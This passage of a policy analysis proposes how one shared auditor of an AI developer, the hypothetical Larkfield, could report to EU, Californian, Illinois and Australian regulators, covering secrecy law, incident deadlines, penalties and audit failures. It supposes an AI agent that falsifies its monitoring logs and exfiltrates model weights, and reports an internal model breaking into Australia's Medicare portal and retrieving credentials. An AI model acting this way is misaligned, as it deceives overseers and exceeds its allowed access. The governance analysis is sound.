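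The auditor should first collect Larkfield's evidence under its contract with Larkfield, with Larkfield's consent to share it with all four members, and then send each member its own copy. This could solve much of the problem, because the EU would then need Article 78 only for material that the AI Office adds, such as its own analysis. No court has considered such an arrangement, and European lawyers would need to check whether the auditor's work for the AI Office would bring the rest of its evidence under the secrecy duty.

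Paragraph 4 preserves the authorities' existing rights and duties to exchange information and issue warnings, "including in the context of cross-border cooperation", which might help with urgent notices. But paragraph 5 deals specifically with non-EU regulators, so the members should not rely on paragraph 4 to share information with Canberra.

### What members may do with a report

A member could use a report for purposes the developer didn't expect. Cooley warns companies that audit findings could become evidence in investigations and lawsuits. A developer that fears this will tell the auditor less.

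The Australian committee's answer is limited use. Regulators could not impose penalties using information about potential unauthorised activity that the law had forced a company to give certain authorities, but they could still investigate independently and impose penalties based on what they found (Piper Alderman). The government has not committed to this and did not mention limited use in its November announcement, although the official review of the Medicare breach recommended exploring protections for companies that report (Piper Alderman).

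If Larkfield reports an incident and only Australia promises not to use the report against it, the Illinois attorney general could still do so after reading the same document. All four members would have to make the promise for it to give the developer much protection. They should limit it to urgent notices and the developer's own incident reports, because including the annual audit would leave Illinois with an audit it could hardly enforce.

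The members also need to agree on who else in each government may read a report. In the Medicare case, the Australian agency that ran the portal brought in the Australian Signals Directorate, which defends government networks and gathers foreign intelligence. That was sensible, but an American regulator might hesitate to send a list of Larkfield's weaknesses to another country's intelligence agency. The agreement could let members pass on urgent notices for cyber defence but require each regulator to keep the security annex to itself.

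Freedom-of-information laws could also make the reports public. The FRONTIER Act exempts material that the Under Secretary receives under its section on IVOs, but the annual compliance audit is in a different section. The exemption also applies only to the federal law. If ten state attorneys general opted to receive the reports, journalists could also request them under ten state records laws. Before the scheme begins, each member should have to show which exemption would cover each report. A member that cannot protect the security annex from disclosure should read it without keeping a copy.

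Professional secrecy rules can also bind the auditor itself. In Germany, for example, an accountant who reveals a client's secrets without authority may be committing a crime. The client's consent usually removes the problem, so Larkfield's consent should name every organisation in the audit team.

### The Swift subpoenas

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US Treasury began serving subpoenas on Swift, the payment-messaging company, to trace terrorists' money. Swift is Belgian, but it kept copies of its messages at a centre in the United States, where American subpoenas could reach them. American newspapers revealed the programme in June 2006. That autumn, Belgium's privacy commission and the EU's data protection authorities concluded that Swift had broken European privacy rules.

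The central banks that oversee Swift had known since 2002 that one government was using subpoenas to take data from the company, which served them all. They had decided that the subpoenas fell outside their oversight because it concerned financial stability. The European Central Bank later told the European Parliament that professional secrecy had prevented it from informing other authorities.

At the end of 2009, Swift stopped storing its European messages in the United States, so the US government had to negotiate with the EU for access to them. The European Parliament rejected a first agreement in February 2010, and a second took effect that August.

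Under the 2010 agreement, the Treasury may use the data only against terrorism. Europol, the EU's police agency, checks whether each request is necessary and narrow enough, and overseers in Washington can block searches. But in 2011 Europol's data protection supervisors found that the written requests were too vague to assess properly and that American officials had given some of the information only orally.

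Most of the auditor's evidence will come from Larkfield's own servers in California, so an American court could get it directly from Larkfield. An order against the auditor would also give the court whatever the other members had supplied, such as the AI Office's questions or an Australian list of vulnerable government systems. If the auditor were American, storing that material abroad would help less than it helped Swift, because American courts can order a company to produce documents that it controls in other countries. It would be safer for the auditor to read such material on the member's own systems and take no copy.

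### Clauses for the auditor's contract

For Larkfield, the contract should contain at least these terms:

1. Larkfield consents to the auditor's giving all five kinds of report to the four members, and cannot withdraw that consent during the contract or for five years afterwards.
2. Larkfield tells the auditor within two hours of opening a serious incident, even if the model involved is for internal use only.
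3. The auditor sends each urgent notice to every member at the same time. Larkfield will not ask a court to delay it.
4. Larkfield may correct facts in the other reports. The auditor decides whether to accept each correction, and the members see all the requests.
5. If a law prevents the auditor from sending something, the auditor sends the rest and, if it lawfully can, names the law.
6. If a court or government demands the auditor's papers, the auditor tells Larkfield and every member before complying, unless the law forbids this. It challenges any demand that is broader than necessary.
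7. The auditor keeps each member's confidential material separate from Larkfield's and from the other members'.
8. Larkfield will not sue the auditor, withhold its fee or end the contract over a report that the auditor made in good faith, even if the report proves wrong.

The members should be able to enforce these terms themselves, because Larkfield and an auditor that wants to avoid conflict could otherwise agree to ignore them. Some courts may refuse to enforce Larkfield's promise not to seek an injunction, but the promise would still help the auditor argue that Larkfield had accepted the risk.

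### Incident deadlines

A developer's own duty to report incidents runs alongside the auditor's, and its deadlines vary widely.

| Law or code | Ordinary deadline | Clock starts when the developer | Imminent risk of death or serious injury | Who receives the ordinary report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | 15 days | Discovers the incident | 24 hours | Office of Emergency Services |
| New York RAISE Act | 72 hours | Reasonably believes that an incident occurred | 24 hours | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |
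| Illinois SB 315 | 72 hours | Reasonably believes that an incident occurred | 24 hours | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| EU Code of Practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm | Learns that its model was involved | No separate deadline | AI Office and, where relevant, national authorities |

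The Code's deadlines apply to the developers that sign it. According to Cooley, the Illinois deadline starts running once a developer has facts that support a reasonable belief, so the developer cannot delay it by waiting for a full investigation.

Suppose that on a Monday in June 2028, an AI agent working inside Larkfield falsifies its monitoring records and copies the weights of an unreleased model to a rented server outside the company. Larkfield has signed the Code. All times are in California time.

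| Time | What happens | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Monday 09:00 | An engineer notices network traffic that is missing from the agent's log | None yet; the cause could be a faulty log |
| 11:00 | Larkfield opens a serious incident | It has until 13:00 to tell the auditor |
| 12:30 | Larkfield calls the auditor | Two auditors start to read the network records |
| 13:00 | The security team establishes what the agent did | The deadlines in Illinois, the EU and California start to run |
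| 16:00 | The auditor sends an urgent notice and phones each duty officer | It is 18:00 in Illinois, 01:00 on Tuesday in Brussels and 09:00 on Tuesday in Canberra |
| Tuesday 10:00 | Larkfield learns that a stranger has downloaded the copy | The auditor sends an update; if this creates an imminent risk to life, Larkfield has 24 hours to report it |
| Thursday 13:00 | | Illinois deadline |
| Saturday 13:00 | | EU deadline for a serious cybersecurity breach |
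| Tuesday 13:00, 15 days after discovery | | California deadline |

The auditor's notice reaches all four members within three hours of the security team's discovery. Without it, Larkfield's home state could be the last of the three states to hear, 12 days after Illinois. Australia's own deadline depends on a law that does not yet exist.

The auditor's notice would not excuse Larkfield from filing its own reports. Larkfield might argue that California's deadline does not apply, because the state counts stolen weights as a critical safety incident only if the theft leads to death or injury. California also counts a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, but only if the deception shows a materially greater catastrophic risk, which Larkfield could dispute for weeks. The auditor's notice should therefore have a simpler trigger, such as any loss of control over a model or its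 weights.

The 16:00 notice will also be incomplete. It should list what the auditor has confirmed, what it only suspects, and when it will write again.

### The Medicare breach

The delay in 2026 was much longer. In June, OpenAI gave an internal model without the full safeguards of its public products a research question about government spending on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. The model got into the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, which belongs to the government agency Services Australia, and ran commands and retrieved internal files there (IT-Online's *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (2026)). OpenAI says it has found no evidence that the model saw anyone's medical records.

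Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the timeline from almost 100 pages of emails and messages that the government tabled in parliament. The agent got in at around 4 or 5 am Australian time on 19 June. OpenAI's security team had documented the breach by 12 August, after a review that followed the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI emailed Services Australia at 2.42 am on 10 September, at an address for tip-offs from the public.

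Agency staff first noticed the email at 2.12 pm the next day, during a daily check of the inbox. They confirmed the vulnerability on 15 September and took the portal offline that evening. The prime minister's office and Australia's AI Safety Institute heard about it on 19 September, and the public on 24 September (Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026)).

| Stage | Length | What could have shortened it |
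|---|---|---|
| The breach to OpenAI's internal record of it | 54 days | Better monitoring, or an auditor searching the transcripts |
| OpenAI's record to its email | 29 days | A deadline for the developer, or an urgent notice from an auditor |
| The email to the prime minister's office | 9 days | A duty officer to receive it |

A 72-hour deadline from 12 August would have brought the email forward to 15 August, saving 26 of the 92 days. An embedded auditor with a duty to report within 24 hours could have saved two more. The auditor's right to report therefore adds little if the developer obeys a short deadline, but it matters when a developer stays silent about what it knows, as OpenAI did for four weeks.

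Neither right would have shortened the first 54 days, because nobody had noticed the breach yet. OpenAI might never have found it if the attack on Hugging Face had not prompted the company to look. The auditor's searches and the developer's monitoring matter more here than any reporting clause.

The American laws would probably not have helped Australia even if they had applied. California's law counts a loss of control only if it causes death or injury, and the Medicare breach caused neither. The FRONTIER Act's definition has no such condition, but a report under it would have gone to the Under Secretary of Commerce, who would have had no duty to tell the Australian government. Australia had no reporting law of its own for such a case. OpenAI broke no current Australian law, according to HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties*.

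A duty on the developer to notify governments would therefore have saved the most time. The developer would have 72 hours to notify any government whose systems its model enters without permission, regardless of the harm. The auditor's own right would be the backup. The duty has to cover more than one recipient in each country, because OpenAI's models also obtained data from state bodies in New South Wales and Victoria. One national contact could take the notice and pass it on.

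That contact has to be a person on duty. HeadTopics reports that Home Affairs Minister Tony Burke said the time between a vulnerability's detection and its exploitation had fallen from about two and a half years to about ten hours. OpenAI's email went unread for more than 35 hours, and the portal stayed online for another four days.

The government also had reasons to keep the breach quiet. On 18 September, the agency's head of information security told the minister's office that he would ask OpenAI not to publish anything without "mutual agreement" (Information Age). Staying silent for a few days while staff fix a security flaw is reasonable, but no member of a shared scheme should be able to delay a notice to the others out of embarrassment.

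OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, told a parliamentary hearing in October that the company had learned "it is better to inform, even with partial information", and that it would support mandatory reporting (The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (2026)). But partial information can be wrong. The September email said OpenAI had found no evidence that the model accessed credentials, and Services Australia repeated this to its minister. OpenAI later said publicly that the model had retrieved some (IT-Online). An agency that believed the email might have left stolen passwords in use for two weeks. Whoever sends an urgent notice should have to correct any errors as quickly as they sent it, and the agency that receives it should change its passwords without waiting for proof that they were stolen.

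## Acting on an adverse finding

Larkfield's auditor found one copy of the weights whose second approval came 40 minutes late. Suppose it traced the delay to an emergency mode in the approval software, which lets an engineer replacing a failed server start a copy with one approval and get the second afterwards. Anyone who can switch that mode on could take the weights with one accomplice or one careless colleague. The auditor reports both the late approval and the emergency mode as adverse findings. Someone then has to make Larkfield repair the software and decide whether to punish the developer.

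No regulator has acted on a shared audit of an AI developer, so the sequence below is a proposal. Its deadlines come mostly from the medical device scheme.

### From the finding to four decisions

The auditor grades the late approval 2 and the emergency mode 4 on the device scheme's five-point scale. A grade of 4 requires proof of the repair as well as a plan.

| Date | Step | What happens |
|---|---|---|
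| 15 December 2028 | The audit ends and Larkfield receives the findings | Larkfield accepts the facts but replies that it needs some way to replace a failed server at night |
| 30 December | Plan due | Larkfield will keep a third senior employee on call and block every copy until two approvals arrive |
| 14 January 2029 | Proof of repair due | Larkfield sends the new software and its own test results |
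| 18 January | Re-test | The auditor attempts 20 dummy copies without full approval; the software blocks 19 but allows one while the approval server is offline |
| 29 January | Common report due | The members read about the breach, the reply, the repair and the failed re-test |
| 12 February | Second repair deadline | Larkfield makes the software refuse all copies when the server is offline |
| 15 February | Second re-test | The software blocks all 20 attempts |
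| 16 March | Decisions due | Each member acts under its own law, or explains why it will not |

The auditor should choose the conditions of the re-test. Larkfield's own test could easily have passed because its engineers ran it with the server working, although a server failure was the reason for the emergency mode.

By 16 March, the four authorities could reasonably reach four different decisions. Illinois might close the case with a warning, concluding that Larkfield substantially complied because 199 of 200 copies followed the rule. California might seek a penalty, because SB 53 penalises a large developer that breaks its own framework. The AI Office might accept a binding promise to keep the new software, and Australia might ask for the access logs every month until December.

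### Why the auditor should not set the penalty

The auditor knows more about the breach than any regulator does, but if it also recommended fines, engineers would treat every interview as questioning by a prosecutor. The auditor might also leave out a small breach if it expected its report to lead to a $50 million fine for its client. And the right penalty depends on matters outside the audit, such as how many people in each country use the model and whether the company has broken the law there before.

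The EU already lets independent experts evaluate a model on the AI Office's behalf, according to the recital reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 94*, but the power to enforce stays with the authorities. A developer can challenge a public authority's fine in court, which would be much harder if a private firm had set it.

Paying the auditor a share of each fine would be worse still. *Both eyes open* (Bova, 2024) models a market in which a government cannot tell good auditors from bad ones. Good auditing costs more than it earns, and developers see how good their auditor is before deciding how safely to behave. If the government pays mainly for catching breaches, a good auditor who deters developers from unsafe behaviour has no breaches to catch and earns too little to cover its costs. Good auditors then stop investing, and developers can take risks again. The paper recommends paying auditors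 whether or not they catch a breach, unless there is evidence that they missed unsafe behaviour they should have found. The result comes from a model rather than from real auditors, and it assumes one government strong enough to make every developer hire an auditor, which Larkfield's regulators cannot assume.

Deciding on repairs is a middle case. Under the FRONTIER Act, as posted on Rep. Lori Trahan's website, an IVO would need a procedure for prescribing corrective action and checking that the developer carried it out. That seems sensible, because whoever re-tests a repair needs to know what it was supposed to achieve. The auditor could say that no copy may start without two approvals and leave the software design to Larkfield.

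### What each authority can do

The EU has the largest penalties and the clearest power to stop sales. Its rules apply to any provider that places a model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based, as the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* explains. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For Larkfield, 3% of $6 billion is $180 million. The 7% maximum in some news reports is for other breaches of the Act. The provider must have acted intentionally or negligently, and the grounds for a fine include failing to answer a request for information and refusing access for an evaluation. Before it decides, the Commission must share its preliminary findings and hear the provider's answer. The EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase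 the fine.

Article 93 of the EU AI Act allows the European Commission to ask a provider to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The Commission can also ask for measures against a systemic risk, but only if an evaluation under Article 92 has raised serious and substantiated concern. The shared audit would not count as that evaluation unless the Commission had appointed the auditor under its own procedure. Larkfield could resolve the matter faster by offering commitments, which the Commission can make binding before closing the case.

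California's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation of SB 53. The example assumes that a violation of the similar Illinois Act also costs $1 million. Neither sum would be significant for a company of Larkfield's size, although many violations or a court order might be. Illinois can sue a Californian company that does business in the state, and American courts usually enforce one another's money judgments. But those courts have traditionally refused to collect fines for foreign governments, so the Commission might have to recover its fine from Larkfield's assets and customers in Europe.

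| Authority | Largest fine for one breach by Larkfield | Power to stop sales | Action by 4 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| European Commission | $180 million | Yes, through a restriction, withdrawal or recall | Two rounds of questions to OpenAI and Anthropic |
| California | $1 million | Probably only with a court order or a new law | A lawsuit against OpenAI |
| Illinois | $1 million (assumed) | Probably only with a court order or a new law | None under the Act, whose audit duty begins in 2028 |
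| Australia | Depends on the assumed law | Depends on the assumed law | None under the law, which does not exist yet |

### The Commission's questions to developers

The Commission gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on 2 August 2026 and used them the same month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates the first formal requests to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives 29 August. The earlier date is more likely, because Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* had already reported the requests on 26 August.

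One set of requests, sent to developers of the most advanced models, covered security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. Another, about copyright and training data, went to more than 30 companies. The recipients included OpenAI, Anthropic and several Chinese firms, according to Rhein-Zeitung's *KI-Angriffe* (2026). On 6 November, the Commission sent OpenAI and Anthropic further questions about their summer incidents, including which models had caused them (Diário de Notícias' *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic sobre ataques*).

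The August requests were titled "Simple request for information", which may have misled some recipients. According to Mondaq, a company can ignore a simple request for some AI systems. But the European Commission's *Article 91* requires the provider of a general-purpose model to "supply the information requested", and a provider that doesn't can be fined.

Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, told Portuguese journalists that the Commission receives incident reports but has no overall picture, and that it had learned of some cases from the press. She added that companies sometimes do not know what their own agents are doing (ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026)). A shared auditor could help with both problems, since it would search the transcripts itself and report directly to the Commission.

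Asking questions is the mildest step available. An open letter summarised by Uuk urges the EU to be ready to follow up with evaluations, fines and removal from the market, and to build the capacity to verify what developers declare about themselves. The AI Office has limited capacity, with only 40 of its 140 staff working on AI safety earlier in 2026 (Agence Europe's *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*).

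The AI Act may also cover less than the Commission would like. Constantin (2026), in *‘AI must remain under human direction’*, reports that lawyers think the Act's research exemption puts testing outside its scope. Larkfield would certainly raise this, because its two-person rule protects unreleased models. The Commission could answer that the same approval software protects the model Larkfield sells in Europe. No court has ruled on either argument, and until one does, the members should not rely solely on the EU's power to fine.

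### When regulators read one finding differently

In the example, Illinois could close the case while California asks for a penalty, without either being mistaken, because their laws set different criteria. Disagreement is more worrying when two members apply the same criterion. If the AI Office found the second re-test convincing and Australia did not, Larkfield would not know whether it had finished the repair.

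The members should therefore hold a call within two weeks of the common report and agree on one list of repairs, even if they disagree about penalties. Each should then publish a short explanation of its decision. But Larkfield's lawyers will read these explanations too, and would quote the Illinois warning to a Californian judge as evidence that an expert regulator considered the breach trivial. A regulator that foresees this may write an explanation too vague to be useful.

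### Evidence that a court will not accept

Suppose California's attorney general takes the case to court with only the auditor's report. The report says an engineer admitted to using the emergency mode three times before. Larkfield would object that the engineer never said this under oath and that nobody can cross-examine a report. American courts usually accept a company's routine logs if someone familiar with the company's record-keeping can vouch for them, but they are warier of an outsider's account of what somebody said.

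AI regulators could gather their own evidence before going to court, as the FDA does in the device scheme, but on a smaller scale. The auditor would preserve the 200 log entries, record the hash of each file and name the engineer. The attorney general would then only need to demand those entries and question one witness, instead of repeating the whole audit.

This gives Larkfield warning of a lawsuit, and by then the engineer may have a lawyer and remember less. Confidentiality causes another difficulty in Europe. The regulation on fine proceedings, which took effect on 10 August 2026, covers the provider's access to the Commission's file (Future of Life Institute's *Evaluations and Proceedings Implementing Act*). If the Commission relied on evidence Australia had supplied in confidence, Larkfield could ask to see it. Australia might refuse, and the Commission would then probably have to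 prove its case without that evidence.

### Too many penalties, or none

Paying penalties in several jurisdictions for one mistake adds little to a developer's total bill, because the amounts are so unequal. Developers' complaint about paying repeatedly is fair in principle, but if Larkfield paid the maximum in the EU and $1 million each to California and Illinois, the two states would add only about 1%. Answering four sets of lawyers could easily cost more than those two payments.

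Members could still agree that each will penalise only what happened in its own market and will take earlier fines into account. Since 2018, the US Justice Department has asked its prosecutors to consider penalties that other authorities, including foreign ones, have already imposed for the same misconduct. But crediting earlier penalties rewards a developer for settling first with the most lenient regulator. To prevent that, each member should give credit only for money Larkfield has paid, and should never close its own case because another member has closed one.

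I think the opposite problem is more likely. Suppose bringing a case against Larkfield would cost any member $3 million, and the resulting repair would be worth $2 million to each of the four. The repair would be worth $8 million to them together, but no member would profit from acting alone, so each has a reason to wait for another. Within the EU, nobody else can step in if the Commission waits, because it alone enforces the rules for general-purpose models (Freshfields' *EU AI Act unpacked 11 understanding fines under the AI Act*).

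If the members shared the cost of a case that one of them brought, each paying $750,000, every member would gain $1.25 million overall. The agreement could also require every member to decide by a fixed date, as in the example, and to give reasons for doing nothing. But a member that wants to stay on good terms with Larkfield can always find a respectable reason, and a memorandum gives the others no way to make it act.

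### How much leverage the members have

Repairing the approval software would cost Larkfield very little. A demand that it keep all its commitments, including slower releases and years of security work, is a harder case because complying would cost $0.6 billion a year. Larkfield's annual profit is $1.5 billion in the EU, $0.4 billion in Illinois and $0.3 billion in Australia. It will comply if refusing would cost it more than $0.6 billion a year.

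| Members that would bar Larkfield from selling | Profit at stake | Profit at stake minus the cost of complying | Does Larkfield comply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australia | $0.3 billion | −$0.3 billion | No |
| Illinois | $0.4 billion | −$0.2 billion | No |
| Illinois and Australia | $0.7 billion | $0.1 billion | Yes |
| EU | $1.5 billion | $0.9 billion | Yes |
| All three | $2.2 billion | $1.6 billion | Yes |

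Illinois and Australia have a good reason to join the scheme, because they can get Larkfield to act only if they work together. The EU has enough leverage without them, but it may still want their evidence and their support if Washington objects.

Larkfield would rather pay a fine of $180 million every year than spend $600 million on complying. The Commission's power to restrict or withdraw the model is therefore much more useful than its power to fine.

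The calculation assumes that every member can bar Larkfield and certainly will. It also assumes that complying costs the same however many members demand it, that Larkfield cares only about this year's profit, and that the American government stays out of the dispute.

Certainty is the least realistic of these assumptions. If Larkfield thinks there is a probability *p* that the members will carry out their threat, its expected loss is *p* times the profit at stake, and it complies only if that exceeds the cost:

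*p* × profit at stake > $0.6 billion

For the EU alone, *p* has to be above 40% (0.6 ÷ 1.5). If all three members act together, it has to be above only about 27%. If Illinois and Australia act without the EU, the threshold is about 86%, because their combined market is worth little more than the cost of compliance. If Larkfield's lawyers put the chance of a ban at 70% in each of those two places, the expected loss is $0.49 billion, which is less than the cost of compliance, so Larkfield refuses. Even 70% is a high estimate, because Illinois would probably need a new law or a court order to stop sales at all.

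### The dispute over Chinese audit papers

The best-known case of a government using market access to obtain audit evidence comes from financial auditing. A 2002 law requires any accounting firm that audits a US-listed company to accept inspections by the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board (PCAOB). China refused for more than a decade to let the board fully inspect firms in mainland China and Hong Kong, citing sovereignty and state secrets. Chinese companies continued to sell shares in New York during that time, so the refusal had little effect on them.

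The Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, enacted in December 2020, required the US Securities and Exchange Commission to ban trading in a company's shares if the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board could not inspect the company's auditor for three consecutive years. Congress later cut the period to two years. In December 2021, the board formally declared that Chinese authorities were preventing complete inspections.

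The two governments' regulators reached an agreement on 26 August 2022, 20 months after the Act became law. It let the board choose which firms and audits to inspect, interview staff and see complete audit papers, though some personal data was view-only. Two weeks earlier, five large state-owned companies, including PetroChina and China Life, had announced they would leave the New York Stock Exchange. As a result, some of the papers Beijing probably most wanted to protect never had to come up for inspection again.

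More than 30 of the board's staff then spent nine weeks in Hong Kong inspecting KPMG Huazhen and PwC Hong Kong. In December 2022, the board announced that it had obtained complete access for the first time. Its reports, published in May 2023, covered eight audits, four at each firm. The auditor had not gathered enough evidence to support its opinion in all four audits at KPMG Huazhen and three of the four at PwC Hong Kong. The board picks riskier audits to inspect, and it said that high rates of such failures were not unexpected in a first inspection. Even so, some poor work had evidently gone undetected during the years when the board was refused access.

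The board made no new finding of blocked access in 2023 or 2024, but some American politicians want to go further. The *Trusted Foreign Auditing Act of 2025* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2025) is a bill to extend the trading ban to companies from certain countries, evidently including China, that use a "compromised auditor". The definition covers any branch of an accounting firm that is subject to such a country's laws. A firm's Shanghai office would qualify even if the board could read every paper in it. Beijing would then have much less reason to keep allowing inspections, because they would no longer protect companies that use these auditors from the ban.

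One dispute cannot prove that the threat of delisting caused the agreement. But requests alone had produced little for over a decade, and the agreement came within two years of the law. The ban was also close to automatic, so American officials could not easily trade it away.

### When the home government is stronger

In that dispute, the government demanding access also controlled the market the companies needed. Larkfield's home government is the United States, which could obstruct the scheme by classifying evidence, refusing export licences to the auditor's foreign staff, or retaliating against the countries that demand the audit. In August 2025, President Trump threatened tariffs and restrictions on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory.

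If the threat of tariffs reduces the chance of a European or Australian ban to 30%, and Congress overrides Illinois's law, Larkfield's expected loss is $0.45 billion in the EU and $0.09 billion in Australia. The total of $0.54 billion is less than the cost of complying, so Larkfield refuses, even though the markets are worth as much to it as before. The lesson of the Chinese dispute therefore holds only while the members can withstand retaliation.

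They could copy the automatic ban, which would make Larkfield take the threat more seriously. But it would be dangerous for the weaker side, because Washington might defy the threat, and European hospitals and banks would lose a model they depend on. A smaller automatic penalty would be more believable. For instance, public bodies in every member jurisdiction could stop buying from any developer whose security the auditor had been unable to verify for two years. This penalty would be weak, however, because government contracts are only a fraction of the $2.2 billion shown in the table.

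Washington will not necessarily side with the developers. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) is investigating the industry. It sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands of more than 50 pages each in October and has since demanded testimony from Anthropic executives (Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026)), but it has announced no action against either company. The inquiry also covers METR, which investigated incidents for both, so a home government can demand answers from the auditor as well as the developer. There is no sign that the FTC means to obstruct METR's work. The members would do better to offer Washington the common report than to treat it as an opponent from the start.

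### If Larkfield leaves a market

If Australia alone threatened a ban, Larkfield could also leave the country, which would save it $0.3 billion a year compared with complying. Its Australian customers would lose the model, and Australia would lose most of its leverage over a company that could still harm it. The OpenAI model that got into the Medicare portal was internal, so Australia would have been just as exposed if OpenAI had sold nothing there.

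As a condition of sale, a jurisdiction could require a developer that leaves its market to give customers six months' notice and accept one more audit to check that it has made its outstanding repairs. If a developer leaves soon after an adverse finding, the other member jurisdictions should review that finding again. Larkfield might then face a ban in Illinois as well, and losing both markets would cost it more than complying.

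The condition has to be in force before the dispute starts, and even then it is hard to enforce against a company that no longer does business in the country. Australia could ask Larkfield for a deposit when it enters the market, say $30 million, and return it after the last audit. A company that saves ten times that amount each year by leaving could tolerate losing the deposit. A larger deposit would be more effective, but it might deter a smaller developer from ever entering Australia.

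## Supervising the auditor and catching a bad audit

Since Larkfield's four regulators would all rely on one audit, they need a way to catch its mistakes. If a shared audit misses a serious fault 30% of the time, three fully independent audits with the same miss rate would all miss it only 2.7% of the time (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3).

The members could pay for an independent second audit, which would cut the miss rate from 30% to 9%, or spend the same money on making the shared audit more thorough. If doubling the shared audit's budget from $5 million to $10 million halved its miss rate to 15%, the second audit would be the better use of the money.

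But audits of the same company are never fully independent. Suppose that 20 of every 100 serious faults are so well hidden that every ordinary audit misses them. For the overall miss rate to stay at 30%, each audit must also miss 10 of the other 80, or 12.5%. The chance that three audits all miss a fault is then:

0.20 + 0.80 × 0.125³ ≈ 20.2%

| Arrangement | Cost | Miss rate if audits are fully independent | Miss rate if 20 in 100 faults fool every ordinary audit |
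|---|---|---|---|
| One shared audit | $5 million | 30% | 30% |
| Shared audit and a second audit | $10 million | 9% | 21.3% |
| Three separate audits | $15 million | 2.7% | 20.2% |
| One shared audit with double the budget | $10 million | 15% (assumed) | 15% (assumed) |

In this case the better-funded audit is the better choice, provided that the extra money pays for methods that catch some of the hidden faults. A second audit is worth its cost mainly when it works differently from the first.

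### The PIP breast implants

The French company Poly Implant Prothèse (PIP) made silicone breast implants. To sell them in Europe, it needed approval from a notified body, a private certifier designated by a government. It hired the German company TÜV Rheinland, which approved PIP's quality system in 1997 and the design of its silicone implants in 2004. TÜV Rheinland says in *Decisions of the French Supreme Court in the PIP breast implant case* (2023) that its role was to verify PIP's procedures, not to test the finished implants.

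From October 2002, PIP filled many implants with a cheap, unapproved gel. TÜV visited 13 times between 1997 and January 2010 and never found a breach, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin. The French medicines agency discovered the fraud in March 2010 during its own inspection.

A ruling by France's highest civil court, the Cour de cassation's *Pourvoi n° 21-14.843* (2023), shows how TÜV's audit visits missed PIP's use of unapproved gel. PIP's employees hid the gel only when they knew an audit was coming. They also deleted its purchase from the company's database, but they did not falsify the records of the approved gel. Those records showed that PIP bought no approved gel in 2004, although it made about 20,000 implants that year. TÜV's auditors had checked the purchasing department.

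TÜV argued that comparing purchases with production was complicated, because an auditor would have to separate this gel from many other materials and allow for old stock and cancelled orders. Those difficulties might excuse missing a small shortfall, but an auditor can find out that a manufacturer has bought none of the gel for a year by asking the supplier.

Some of the 13 visits took place before the fraud began. If only six came afterwards, and each had an independent 30% chance of missing it, the chance of all six missing it was about 1 in 1,400. It is much more likely that the visits shared a weakness, so repeating them added little. Larkfield's auditor would run the same risk if it sampled agent runs every year from a list Larkfield had compiled and never compared that list with the bills for computing time.

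TÜV's certificate let PIP put the European CE mark on its implants. The mark gave PIP access to more than 60 countries, according to Swissinfo's *Tribunal francés dicta indemnizaciones para 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos*. PIP exported 84% of its production, according to W Radio's *Justicia de Francia ordena indemnizar a 371 mujeres por implantes mamarios defectuosos* (2026). W Radio reports sales of about half a million implants, while Le Quotidien du Médecin reports sales of nearly a million and about 400,000 victims, mainly in Latin America. The higher sales figure fits 400,000 victims better, since most women receive two implants.

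In May 2000, the United States refused to let PIP sell its silicone implants. TÜV told the court that nobody had informed it of this decision. Members of a shared scheme should have to tell the auditor about any refusal or suspicion of their own so that it can follow up.

### What the courts decided about TÜV

In 2017, the Court of Justice of the European Union held that a notified body had no general duty to make unannounced visits, test devices or examine business records. It had to act only when it had evidence that a device might not comply with the rules.

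French courts disagreed about what this meant for TÜV. The appeal court in Aix-en-Provence cleared the company in 2015, but in 2021 it found TÜV liable in another case and awarded 13,456 women a provisional €3,000 each (Cour d'appel d'Aix-en-Provence's *Confirmation des jugements du tribunal de commerce de Toulon* (2021)). A court in Paris limited TÜV's liability to the period from September 2006, and one in Versailles rejected claims by more than 200 women living in Sweden.

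The Cour de cassation upheld the finding against TÜV in May 2023. It accepted that the gap in the purchasing records was itself evidence of a possible breach and justified an unannounced visit. But it overturned the part of the ruling that made TÜV liable from April 2001, before the fraud began, and sent the question of damages to a court in Lyon. The court confirmed in 2024 that a certifier could be liable for failing to make such visits, according to Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026).

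TÜV correctly points out that the criminal courts treated it as a victim of PIP's fraud. This is compatible with the civil rulings, because a company can be both deceived and careless.

In January 2026, a court in Toulon ordered TÜV to pay 371 women between €6,000 and €47,000 each. Until then, French courts had awarded only advance payments. The women's lawyer expects more such rulings over the next two years, by which time some victims will have waited 18 years for a final sum.

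### The Boeing 737 MAX

The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX in March 2017. Under long-standing agreements, other countries' authorities check selected points on a new American aircraft and otherwise rely on the FAA. This makes the FAA something like a shared auditor, although it is a public regulator that works for one government.

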